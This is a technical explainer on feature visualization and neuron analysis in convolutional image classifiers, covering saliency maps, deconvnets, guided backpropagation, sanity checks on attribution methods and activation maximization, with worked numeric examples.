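# Feature visualization and neuron analysis in convolutional networks

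## What there is to look at inside a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as a label, by passing it through a sequence of layers. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts example by example until the answers are mostly right. Feature visualization and neuron analysis are ways of finding out what the parts of a trained network respond to. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2009 and 2021, largely on networks that name the main object in a photograph.

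ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that people sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. Its yearly contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, an eight-layer network with 60 million weights that won the 2012 contest. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won in 2014 with a twelfth of AlexNet's weights. InceptionV1 later became the main network studied in the visualization essays in the online journal Distill.

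In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's team had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An entry made an error when the correct label was not among its five best guesses for an image. (The figure of 16.4%, which is also quoted, is for the team's entry that used no training images from outside the contest.) Two years later the winning error rate was 6.67%, but it was unclear why the winning networks worked. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory" as science. They also saw it as a practical problem, because designers had to improve their networks by trial and error.

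### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer runs filters over it. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter a step and repeats the calculation.

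Take a grey image, with one number per pixel and higher numbers for brighter pixels, and a 3×3 filter whose left column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1. Over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Row of the patch | Pixels | Weights | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | −1 + 0 + 9 = 8 |
| Middle | 0, 3, 8 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 + 0 + 8 = 8 |
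| Bottom | 2, 4, 9 | −1, 0, 1 | −2 + 0 + 9 = 7 |

The total is 23. Each filter also has a bias, a constant that training adjusts along with the weights. If the bias is −3, the result is 20. Finally, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation here is 20. If the patch is flipped left to right, the total becomes −23, the bias lowers it to −26, and the activation is zero. An evenly grey patch also gives an activation of zero. So this filter detects a vertical edge with the bright side on the right.

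The filter applies the same nine weights at every position, and the grid of outputs is called a channel, or feature map. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the output width as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where i is the input width in pixels, k is the filter width, s is the step between positions (the stride), and p is the number of zeros added on each side. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 filters, each 7×7 with a stride of 2. With three zeros added on each side, they turn a 224×224 image into 64 channels of 112×112.

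A first-layer filter has one weight per pixel and colour, so it can be printed as a tiny colour image. When Krizhevsky and colleagues printed AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters, they saw stripes at various angles and coloured blobs. Reading the weights directly stops working from the second layer on, where the input is a stack of channels instead of a picture and a filter needs weights for each channel it reads. One filter in AlexNet's third layer covers 3×3 positions across 256 channels, which makes 2,304 weights. These weights apply to the outputs of other filters, and printing them doesn't produce a recognizable image.

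Max pooling layers sit between some of the convolutional layers. They slide a window over each channel and keep only the largest activation in it. AlexNet uses 3×3 windows with a stride of 2. Pooling shrinks the channel and often leaves the output unchanged when the image shifts slightly, but it loses some precision about where a feature was.

Stacking layers widens an activation's receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the width of this field for a plain chain of layers. The width is 1 plus, for every layer, (k − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where k is the layer's kernel width. A 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 and another 3×3 convolution give 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. The receptive field at the final feature map is 195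 pixels wide in a version of AlexNet and 699 in one of InceptionV1's successors, far wider than a 224-pixel image. These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the activation than those at the edge, and *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) showed that the influence has a bell-shaped distribution and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

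AlexNet ends in three fully connected layers, in which each neuron has its own weight for every output of the layer below, and the grid of positions disappears. InceptionV1 gets rid of the grid differently: it averages each of its 1,024 last channels over all positions and has a single fully connected layer after that. Either way the final layer produces 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

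P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Now let the second and third logits fall to 0. The first class rises to 98.7% although its own logit has not moved.

That last property matters when generating an image of a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized logits because a search for high probability can succeed by suppressing the other classes. When they tried maximizing probabilities, the images were poor. The Distill essay *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better images from logits but leaves the cause open. Another possible cause is that optimizing through the softmax is harder.

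### Single cells and single units

Studying a visual system one element at a time is a practice that comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, inserted electrodes into the visual cortex of forty anaesthetized cats, projected patterns of white light onto a screen and recorded which patterns changed a cell's firing. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light could influence that cell's firing.

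They classed 233 of their 303 cortical cells as "simple". These cells had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side with straight boundaries between them, and a map of the regions could usually be used to predict roughly how the cell would respond to a new shape. For many of these cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly. For others it was an edge, with the bright part over the excitatory region. Diffuse light over the whole field produced little or no response. The 3×3 filter above has the same layout as the edge cells, and it does not respond to uniform grey.

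The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with small spots of light did not predict their responses. One did not respond to round spots of any size but did respond to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel discovered this by trying many shapes.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare feature visualization to the way neuroscientists look for the stimuli that a cell responds to most strongly. An artificial network is in some ways easier to study than a brain, because a researcher can read every activation, calculate how it depends on every pixel, and run the network again with any part switched off.

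It is less obvious what in a network corresponds to a cell. In a fully connected layer, it is the neuron, which gives one number per image. In a convolutional layer, a neuron in the strict sense is one filter at one position. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters at 13×13 positions each, hence 43,264 neurons. The 169 neurons that apply the same filter form a channel, and they share all their weights and differ only in position. Researchers therefore usually try to explain the channel, though they often call it a neuron. This leaves far fewer things to explain, since AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons if every position counts, while its five convolutional layers have 1,376 channels. "Unit" commonly means a channel in a convolutional layer and a neuron in a fully connected one. A channel produces a whole map of activations for each image, so to rank images by a channel's response, researchers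 first have to reduce the map to one number, such as its maximum or its mean.

A layer is all the channels, or all the neurons, at one stage of the network. Its activations can also be treated as coordinates in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, say 0.6 times one channel plus 0.8 times another, and a single unit is a direction along one axis. Researchers disagree about whether other directions are better objects of study than the axes. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count any single number that a network computes from its input as a possible unit, a definition that covers both.

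### The gradient with respect to the pixels

In the patch with an activation of 20, raising the top right pixel from 9 to 10 increases the activation to 21. Raising the top left pixel from 1 to 2 instead lowers it to 19, and changing a pixel in the middle column has no effect. These rates of change, +1, −1 and 0, form the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. For a single filter with a positive output, they are the filter's weights. In the flipped patch, the sum before the ReLU was −26, so a small change to any pixel leaves the activation at zero and the whole gradient is zero.

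Simonyan and colleagues extend the idea to a deep network's score for a class. If the score were a linear function of the image, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would show how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image, the score is approximated by a linear function whose w is the gradient of the score at that image. A different image has a different gradient.

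Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule in one backward pass through the network, from the score down, layer by layer. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the gradient to the position that held the maximum.

Training relies on backpropagation as well, and this invites confusion. In training, the quantity at the top is the loss L, which measures how wrong the network is on a batch of labelled images, and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. In visualization the weights stay fixed, the quantity at the top is an activation a, and the gradient is with respect to the image x. Leaving out refinements, the two updates are:

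- Training: w ← w − ε ∂L/∂w
- Visualization: x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x

with ε a small step size. For the 3×3 filter, the derivative of the activation with respect to the top right weight is 9, the pixel under it; with respect to that pixel it is 1, the weight over it. Krizhevsky and colleagues repeated the training update in batches of 128 images for roughly 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. The visualization update changes nothing in the network. A researcher can also skip the update and look at the gradient itself, as a map of the image.

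### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers have asked what activates a unit most, which pixels of an image mattered, which named concept a unit matches, and what the network loses without that unit. Early terminology did little to distinguish these questions. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used the heading "Feature Visualization" for pictures that trace a channel's activation back to structures in particular photographs, which is closer to attribution by the definitions in the paper *Feature Visualization*.

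The question of what excites a unit most covers all possible inputs. The answer is one or more images, either photographs from a dataset or pictures made by optimization.

The question of which pixels mattered is about one input, and usually about the network's final output. A saliency map shows the size of the class score's gradient at every pixel, a definition that the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives. The gradient measures where a small change would alter the score, which is not necessarily what the score is based on. Zeiler and Fergus used a cruder test, covering parts of the image with a grey square. In one photograph of a car, the strongest channel of the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel, so a correct account of that channel would not have identified the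 part of the image that mattered most to the output.

Matching a unit to a named concept needs labels, and it needs images on which the unit is silent. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate why with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active on the first three only. All three show pets, and all three show animals, so a person who sees nothing but the active images has no grounds to choose between the two names. Intersection over union does separate them. It divides the number of images that are both active and labelled with the concept by the number that are either, and gives 3/3 for "pet", 3/6 for "animal" and 2/3 for "dog". (With labels for regions instead of whole images, the same ratio compares areas.)

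Ablation tests a unit's causal effect on the network's accuracy by setting the unit's output to zero, running the test images again and comparing the results. A striking preferred image does not predict this effect, because other units may serve the same function, or later layers may give this one little weight. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined the effect of removing units after earlier experiments had found that removing those selective for a single class did not appear to hurt overall accuracy more than removing others.

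## Tracing an activation back to the pixels

A filter's weights can be displayed as a picture only in the first layer. To study higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus started with photographs that strongly excited a channel. They took one strong activation and passed it back through the network, layer by layer, to see which structures in the photograph had caused it. They did this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained network's layers in reverse. Earlier deconvnets had learned features from unlabelled images, but this one was used only as a probe and had no training of its own.

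The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network. In every max pooling window, record which position held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: move each value back to the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else in the window.
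4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, since the activations in the original network are never negative.
5. Filter: convolve the result with the transposed filters, which are the layer's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

Say a 2×2 pooling window holds 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 below. The 7 goes up to the next layer, and the switch records "top right". If a value of 4 then comes down, unpooling puts it at the top right and fills the other three places with zeros. Filtering on the way down multiplies the filter by the incoming value and adds the result to the patch below. With the 3×3 edge filter, a value of 5 adds −5, 0 and 5 to each row of the patch. Results from neighbouring positions overlap and add up.

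The switches come from one photograph, so the result resembles a small piece of that photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

### What the projections looked like

A single projection would not show the variety of inputs that strongly activate a channel. Zeiler and Fergus therefore found the nine strongest activations of each channel across the ImageNet validation images, projected each one separately, and showed the projections next to the image patches they came from.

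Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 channels responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The projections were often more uniform than the patches. For one layer-5 channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed only the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the patches would probably have looked for a link between the objects.

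Projections made during training showed the lower layers settling within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

The pictures also had a practical use. When Zeiler and Fergus looked at AlexNet's first two layers, they noticed two faults. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, meaning false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely, and they blamed the first layer's stride of 4. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and cut the stride to 2. Zeiler and Fergus report these errors on ImageNet:

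| Network | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Their replication of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Changed network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Five changed networks together had a top-5 error of 15.3% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for five of the original kind. This gain can't be credited to the first layer alone, because the changed network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in layers 3 to 5. AlexNet's connections in those layers were sparse because the model was split across two graphics processors.

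### Covering parts of the photograph

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the total activity of the strongest layer-5 channel, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph with several people and a dog, the strongest channel responded to the people's faces, but the classifier's output depended on the dog.

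Whenever the grey square covered the region shown in a channel's projection, the channel's activity dropped strongly, and Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of the method. The drop is good evidence that the projection has the right location, but it hardly tests the pattern shown there, because any picture of the same region would have passed the test, including one made by an edge detector. The square also produces images unlike those the network was trained on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, lists occlusion among the methods that can give implausible explanations for this reason.

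Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats a dog's left eye in one picture like a dog's left eye in another. They covered the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs and compared the signs of the resulting changes in the activations. In layer 5 the average disagreement between photographs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random regions. By layer 7 the difference between face parts and random regions had almost disappeared. Five images are few, but the result fits the idea that the middle of the network represents parts of objects.

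### Three ways through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient. Each pixel has three colour values, so their saliency map records the largest absolute value among the three gradients. Making the map requires no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. Pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency gave a colour model of the object, and pixels below the 30th percentile gave one of the background. A standard segmentation program then used these models to separate the object from the background. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, though the result is partly due to the segmentation program.

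Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet is closely related to backpropagation. Both use the same flipped filters to go backward through a convolution, and backpropagation's rule for max pooling does the same job as the deconvnet's switches. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation's rule depends on the forward input and the deconvnet's depends on the signal being passed backward.

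Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined both rules and called the result guided backpropagation. Take three ReLUs whose inputs on the forward pass were 2, −1 and 3, and suppose the signals arriving from above are −1, 4 and 5:

| Method | Passes the signal where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | the forward input was positive | (−1, 0, 5) |
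| Deconvnet | the backward signal is positive | (0, 4, 5) |
| Guided backpropagation | both were positive | (0, 0, 5) |

The −1 at the first ReLU means that raising this value would lower the activation under study, so it is evidence against the unit or class. Only the gradient keeps this signal. At the second ReLU, the negative forward input blocks the gradient, but the deconvnet still passes a 4. Guided backpropagation keeps only the third signal, because that ReLU was active and raising its value would raise the activation under study. Neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

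They wanted a new rule because their network used convolutions with a stride of 2 instead of max pooling, so there were no switches to record. Without switches, the deconvnet gave no recognizable structure for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures. To compare the methods fairly, they added max pooling to the trained network, and guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches. Since adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

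### Whether the picture shows the unit or the photograph

A method can produce a sharp, realistic picture by redrawing the input image, so sharper pictures don't necessarily explain a unit better. The pooling switches and the pattern of active ReLUs both come from the input and contain a lot of information about it. A method could use them to recover the outlines of whatever is in the image, with almost no information from the unit it is supposed to explain.

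In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the pictures made by tracing a neuron's activation back to the pixels describe that neuron. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the switches and ReLU patterns fixed. Then they sent back signals from the most active neuron, a randomly chosen neuron and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The resulting pictures would have differed if they described neurons, but they barely did, and the differences were smallest for the final layer. This held for the gradient, the deconvnet and a version with the guided rule.

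Their result undermines the usual way of reading a projection. Researchers choose the photograph because it excites the unit, so it is already evidence of what the unit responds to. The backward pass should narrow that down, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it does so only weakly. This criticism applies less to the grass channel than it would to a neuron in the final layer, because the channel is in a convolutional layer and its nine projections agreed with one another. Still, the obvious check would have been to cover the grass, and none of the three published occlusion examples involved that channel. Mahendran and Vedaldi also noted that their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the originals, perhaps because they could not obtain the custom network that Zeiler and Fergus had used.

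They then tested the effects of the switches and the ReLU rule separately by building eight backward passes, combining each of four ReLU rules with or without switches. Rectifying the backward signal was necessary for clear edges, while the switches improved the pictures only slightly. However, the switches were more informative than the ReLU patterns when they trained a second network to reconstruct images. Adding switches to the ReLU patterns cut the reconstruction error by 46%, while adding ReLU patterns to the switches cut it by 15%. So a picture's crispness does not depend simply on how much information about the input goes into it.

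The maps were still useful for finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed the maps for 4,276 images with marked foregrounds to a segmentation program and measured how well its output overlapped the marked regions, using intersection over union. With AlexNet, gradient maps scored 57.1%, maps with the guided rule 55.6% and deconvnet maps 48.3%. A blurry blob, the same for every image, scored 46.3%. The gradient and the guided rule evidently pick out whatever object the network has detected, even though choosing a different neuron hardly changes the map.

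### Why guided backpropagation redraws its input

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, in which every weight is drawn independently from the same zero-centred normal distribution. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score approximately returns the input image, whereas the gradient and the deconvnet return random noise.

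In a toy example, a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 1), and there are four filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each filter appears twice, once with a weight of +1 to the class score and once with a weight of −1. Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a positive output on this patch.

- The gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight to the class. Every +1 copy cancels a −1 copy, and the sum is (0, 0).
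- The deconvnet drops the copies with weight −1 but ignores which filters were active. The four remaining filters add up to (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation keeps the filters that were active and have weight +1. These are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 1), the patch itself.

With random filters the cancellation is imperfect, which is where the noise comes from, but the principle carries over. Filters that are active on a patch y all lie on the same side as y. Their sideways components cancel on average and what remains points along y:

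E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where w is a random filter and c is the standard deviation of its weights. The class never enters. Guided backpropagation does this for every patch and puts the patches together into an image.

Small filters help because the number of filters needed grows with patch size. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand suffice for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Max pooling helps the deconvnet in the random network. The largest value in a window is nearly always positive, so the switches send the signal only to active filters and the deconvnet starts to behave like guided backpropagation.

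A trained network is a harder case. Nie and colleagues argue that its early filters respond to edges and drop patches without them, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. To explain why the choice of class has no effect, they point out that two neurons in the first fully connected layer have almost identical histograms of weights. This is the weakest step in their argument, since two neurons can have the same histogram and quite different weights at each position. Their experiments on the trained VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, are more convincing. For each of 10,000 images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the resulting pictures. It was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat.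 The gradient map changed a lot, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

The two studies seem to disagree about the gradient, as Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change between neurons and Nie and colleagues measured a large one. This may be due to how they compared the maps, since two noisy maps can cover the same object and look alike while differing at nearly every pixel.

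### Randomizing the weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for any attribution method. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 stages, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working down until no trained weights were left. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals, using rank correlations and two measures of visual similarity. They also ran the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and repeated it with one layer randomized at a time.

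The gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did the maps from GradCAM, a method that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and adds them up into a coarse map. Guided backpropagation showed no change however much of the network was randomized, and neither did a combination of it with GradCAM. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures of an X-ray of a child's hand for a network trained to estimate bone age and a copy with completely random weights.

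Some methods multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated gradients does roughly this, but averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. In these maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The signs had become meaningless, which a person looking at the outline would not have noticed.

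In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Shuffling leaves no relationship between images and labels for a map to explain, and such a network does no better than chance on new images. Gradient and GradCAM maps again differed from those of a properly trained network, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

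They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most. This is partly due to convolution itself. In a network with one random 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding filter positions are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even though the filter is untrained.

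A map that fails the test doesn't depend on the weights, so it can't help anyone find a fault in them. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a method could pass by producing a different meaningless pattern for every network. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way of ruling methods out for certain tasks, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Others have concluded more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the weight test to a new image classifier and took the low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

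### Replies and newer backward passes

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When a photograph has one obvious object, the maps can't differ much. The study therefore used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

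This fairly corrects the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. It doesn't address the complaint about classes, because it compares two networks trained for different tasks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared two classes within one network. The findings can both be true if training determines which parts of an image get through the convolutional layers and the choice of class makes little difference after that.

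Another reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), concerned the order of randomization. It found that the weight-randomization test and occlusion-style tests rank attribution methods differently. According to the summary in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), randomizing from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so large activations still contribute strongly to the map. A method that relies on them will look insensitive to the randomization for this reason alone.

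Meanwhile, researchers raised the same objection against other methods. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) examined methods that alter the backward pass, many of which distribute the signal at each layer in proportion to positive contributions only. Each such step multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and the product of many of these matrices approaches a matrix that gives the same pattern for every starting signal. For example, suppose each of two units passes two thirds of its signal straight down and one third to the other's position. After three layers, a starting signal of (1, 0) becomes about (0.52, 0.48), and (0, 1) becomes about (0.48, 0.52). After a few more layers the results are nearly identical, so the explanation barely depends on which class was chosen. Methods that use the true gradient do not have this problem.

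Zheng and colleagues combined the two explanations. They showed that guided backpropagation and several of the other altered rules all remove negative terms during the backward pass, and that in a random network with one hidden layer this moves the result towards the input. Their proof makes weaker assumptions than that of Nie and colleagues because it does not require normally distributed weights. They conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses, and that researchers were wrong to read them as a score for each pixel. This reading is more modest and more defensible, but the theorem covers only untrained networks, so the claim that the recovered information matters to a trained network's decision depends on experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still gives guided backpropagation as the example of a method that fails sanity checks because of its altered backward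 rule.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, alter the backward pass differently. They keep negative signals, and at each ReLU they multiply the signal by a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the forward input, instead of by exactly 0 or 1. If that number comes from the cumulative normal distribution, the three ReLUs with inputs 2, −1 and 3 turn the signal (−1, 4, 5) into about (−0.98, 0.63, 4.99), so the unit just below its threshold now contributes a little. They treat max pooling similarly and leave the forward pass unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same.

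Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with this rule in four existing procedures and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a transformer. The new rule did better in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localization. One of the four procedures changes the photograph in small steps along the backward signal and recomputes the signal after each step. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, beaks and eyes appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich, while ordinary gradients under the same settings produced mostly noise. The result clearly depends on the chosen class, unlike that of guided backpropagation. But the method no longer only traces an activation through a fixed photograph, because each step changes the pixels and therefore which ReLUs are active. Mahendran and Vedaldi had similarly argued that their criticism doesn't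 apply to images optimized from random noise, because the switches and ReLU patterns change with the image and don't come from a photograph chosen in advance.

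## The image a unit responds to most

Activation maximization needs no photograph. It starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. As a formula, the goal is to find

x* = arg max a(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, and "arg max" is the image that makes this activation largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing the norm at ρ keeps the search from raising the activation simply by making every pixel more extreme.

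Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave this definition and the method's name. Their procedure for one unit goes like this:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and use backpropagation to find the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient.
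4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

A search like this ends at whichever peak lies uphill from its starting point, and the activation of a unit in a deep network may have many peaks. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random images per unit and kept the result with the highest activation. They preferred searching to choosing images from the dataset that strongly activate the unit, because a researcher who does that has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, when only part of each image may matter.

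Erhan and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers, which were not convolutional and learned without labels. The training data were either 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide, or 100,000 patches of natural photographs, 12 pixels wide. Some of the optimized images for third-layer units looked like distorted digits, and some of those for the photograph patches looked like corners. The researchers were surprised that most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed each optimized image back into the network and compared the unit it was made for with the other units in the layer. Its activation tended to stand out from theirs.

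With slightly larger patches, 20 pixels wide, searches from different starting points no longer converged on a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked so well because their images were simple. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide has 150,528 values, compared with 144 in a grey patch 12 pixels wide.

### A neuron that responded to cats

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied the method to a much larger network. They wanted to know whether a neuron could learn to respond to faces from unlabeled images. Their training set was one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200×200 pixels. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. As in a convolutional network, each neuron took input from a small patch of the layer below, but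 neurons at different positions did not share weights. They trained the network to reconstruct its input from a sparse set of activations.

Without labels, nobody knows in advance which neuron to look at. Le and colleagues found theirs with a labelled test set of 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces. For every neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted an activation above the threshold as "face" and recorded the best accuracy. They repeated this for cat faces and human bodies:

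| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, untrained network | Best neuron, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.8% |

The cat neuron's accuracy was ten points higher than always answering "no" would give, so it responded more to cats but did not detect them reliably. Choosing the best neuron and threshold on the test images inflates the result, but the same search through an untrained network gained only a point or two, so this explains little of the difference. When the network was trained without the images in which a standard program detected a face, the face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the neuron had learned from the faces in the videos.

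Le and colleagues then looked for the image with norm 1 that activated each neuron most. The results resembled a human face, a cat's face and a human body. The team also printed the test images with the highest activations, since they considered the two methods complementary. The top test images may reflect noise, while optimization can get stuck at a local maximum. The accuracy figures also indicate that the cat neuron detects cats, but less reliably than the picture alone would suggest.

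### The linear case and the class images

For a unit whose response is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, the best image can be worked out by hand. Instead of fixing the norm, subtract a penalty that grows with it:

f(x) = w·x − λ‖x‖²

The gradient of f is w − 2λx. It is zero at x = w/(2λ), which is the only maximum because the penalty curves downward in every direction. With w = (3, 4) and λ = 0.5, the best image is the filter itself, (3, 4). Gradient ascent from a blank image with a step size of 0.5 reaches (1.5, 2), then (2.25, 3), then (2.625, 3.5), and approaches (3, 4).

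Without the penalty there is no maximum, because scaling up the image keeps increasing the response. The image (3, 4) gives a response of 25, and (30, 40) gives 250. Changing λ changes only the intensity, so λ = 0.1 gives (15, 20), the same pattern with more contrast. Fixing the norm at 1 also keeps the pattern and gives (0.6, 0.8). But if the only constraint is that each pixel must lie between −1 and 1, the best image is (1, 1), which no longer shows the difference between the two weights. So even for a linear unit, the image depends partly on the constraint the researcher chose.

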